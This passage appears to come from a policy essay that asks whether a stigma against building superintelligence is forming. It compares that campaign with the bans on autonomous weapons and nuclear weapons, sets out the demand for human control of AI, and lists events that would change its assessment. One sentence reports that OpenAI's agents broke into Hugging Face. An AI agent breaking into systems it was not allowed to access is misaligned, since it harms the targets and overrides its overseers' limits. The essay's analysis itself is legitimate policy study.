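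The record for a ban on superintelligence looks most like the record for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2016, except that the superintelligence ban has a somewhat clearer definition and less support from governments. The superintelligence campaign is younger than the autonomous weapons campaign was then, so a fairer time to compare them would be spring 2029, when it will be three and a half years old.

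The demand for human control has more government support. Leaders of 21 countries endorsed it in September 2026. That is about 11 percent of UN members, and 44 countries short of a third. Few governments now say openly that losing control of AI would be acceptable. Governments mostly argue about who should test models and whether an international body should have a say. The main exception was Trump's claim that the warnings were a hoax, which challenged the reason for having any rule. He later softened the claim.

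Reactions to violations also differ. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody defended the break-in, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, and governments asked for new safeguards. When Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to build smarter AI, no government rebuked them. If building superintelligence were already considered disgraceful, their public promise to keep building would have drawn some official condemnation.

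The control norm is vague, however. "Humans must stay in control" is closer to a moral principle than a norm, in Jurkovich's terms, until someone specifies what a laboratory has to do and when it has to stop.

Campaigners for a ban disagree with many governments about whether the control norm helps the campaign. One argument that it might comes from Rosert and Sauer, who advised opponents of autonomous weapons to ask for an obligation to keep human control instead of a ban, partly because autonomy is hard to define. By that reasoning, the governments' wording could be a better design for superintelligence too, and not just a weaker demand.

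Partial rules can also combine to restrict a practice. Tannenwald describes how nuclear-free zones, arms control treaties and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them gradually narrowed the circumstances in which a government could justify using such weapons. Each agreement created another place where a government would have to defend that decision. Requiring a company to defend a training run to regulators, insurers and foreign inspectors would restrict superintelligence only if at least one of them could refuse permission.

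The companies' objections could strengthen the control norm and weaken support for a ban. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that people who attack one norm often build support for another. When Amodei calls stopping AI undesirable but asks for binding safety rules, he disputes the validity of a ban and proposes a different standard.

Durability is the least certain score, because most of the change came in the few months after the Hugging Face incident. Studies reviewed by Hatz describe a similar period after the invention of the atomic bomb. Between about 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed handing the technology to an international organisation, an idea that would normally have seemed extreme. The proposals failed as the Cold War intensified. If the 2026 demands for control persist through a year without a major incident, or after China takes a clear lead, they will deserve a higher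 durability score.

### What nobody can observe yet

Nobody can score private deliberation, because outsiders have no records from OpenAI, Meta or Alibaba comparable to the minutes of Eisenhower's meetings. This missing evidence is different from a low score. Leaked messages and documents from lawsuits could fill part of the gap, but people usually leak the most striking messages, which may not be typical.

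Compliance is also impossible to measure while nobody can build superintelligence, because a laboratory that stopped today might have failed anyway. Outsiders cannot rule out secret government projects either, which would make public statements a poor guide to what states are doing.

### Observations that would change the assessment

The following events would help to distinguish the three readings. Some would fit more than one, so the details matter.

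- A company drops superintelligence as a goal, says that pursuing it is wrong, and keeps to the decision while it loses staff or investors to a rival. This would support the view that a stigma is forming. If the company blamed cost or technical difficulty, it would support the view that none is.
- A government denies that it is pursuing superintelligence after evidence of a project emerges. The denial would suggest a stigma if the government also called such projects wrong, and would otherwise look more like ordinary military secrecy.
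- A company conceals a project that it once announced. Secrecy could protect ideas from competitors, but if competitors already knew and the company hid the project only from recruits and the public, it would probably be ashamed of it or expect others to condemn it.
- Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigns for a ban. Rosert and Sauer describe these organisations as gatekeepers whose attention has helped weapons issues reach negotiations. Their support would suggest that a norm is forming, especially if a government with a leading laboratory then joined them.
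- The G20 adopts the Manchester Compact but lets laboratories judge their own compliance, and companies then cite it as a reason to reject a ban. This would support the view that they are heading off a stigma, and internal messages showing that they had planned it would strengthen the case.
- A company claims to have built superintelligence, and governments congratulate it while applications and investment rise. This would be strong evidence that no stigma had formed, provided the system really was far more capable than people and the company had not merely renamed a chatbot.
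- The United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres, but either resumes the work as soon as it thinks the other has cheated. This would suggest that fear of a rival had held them back, with no stigma needed to explain it.
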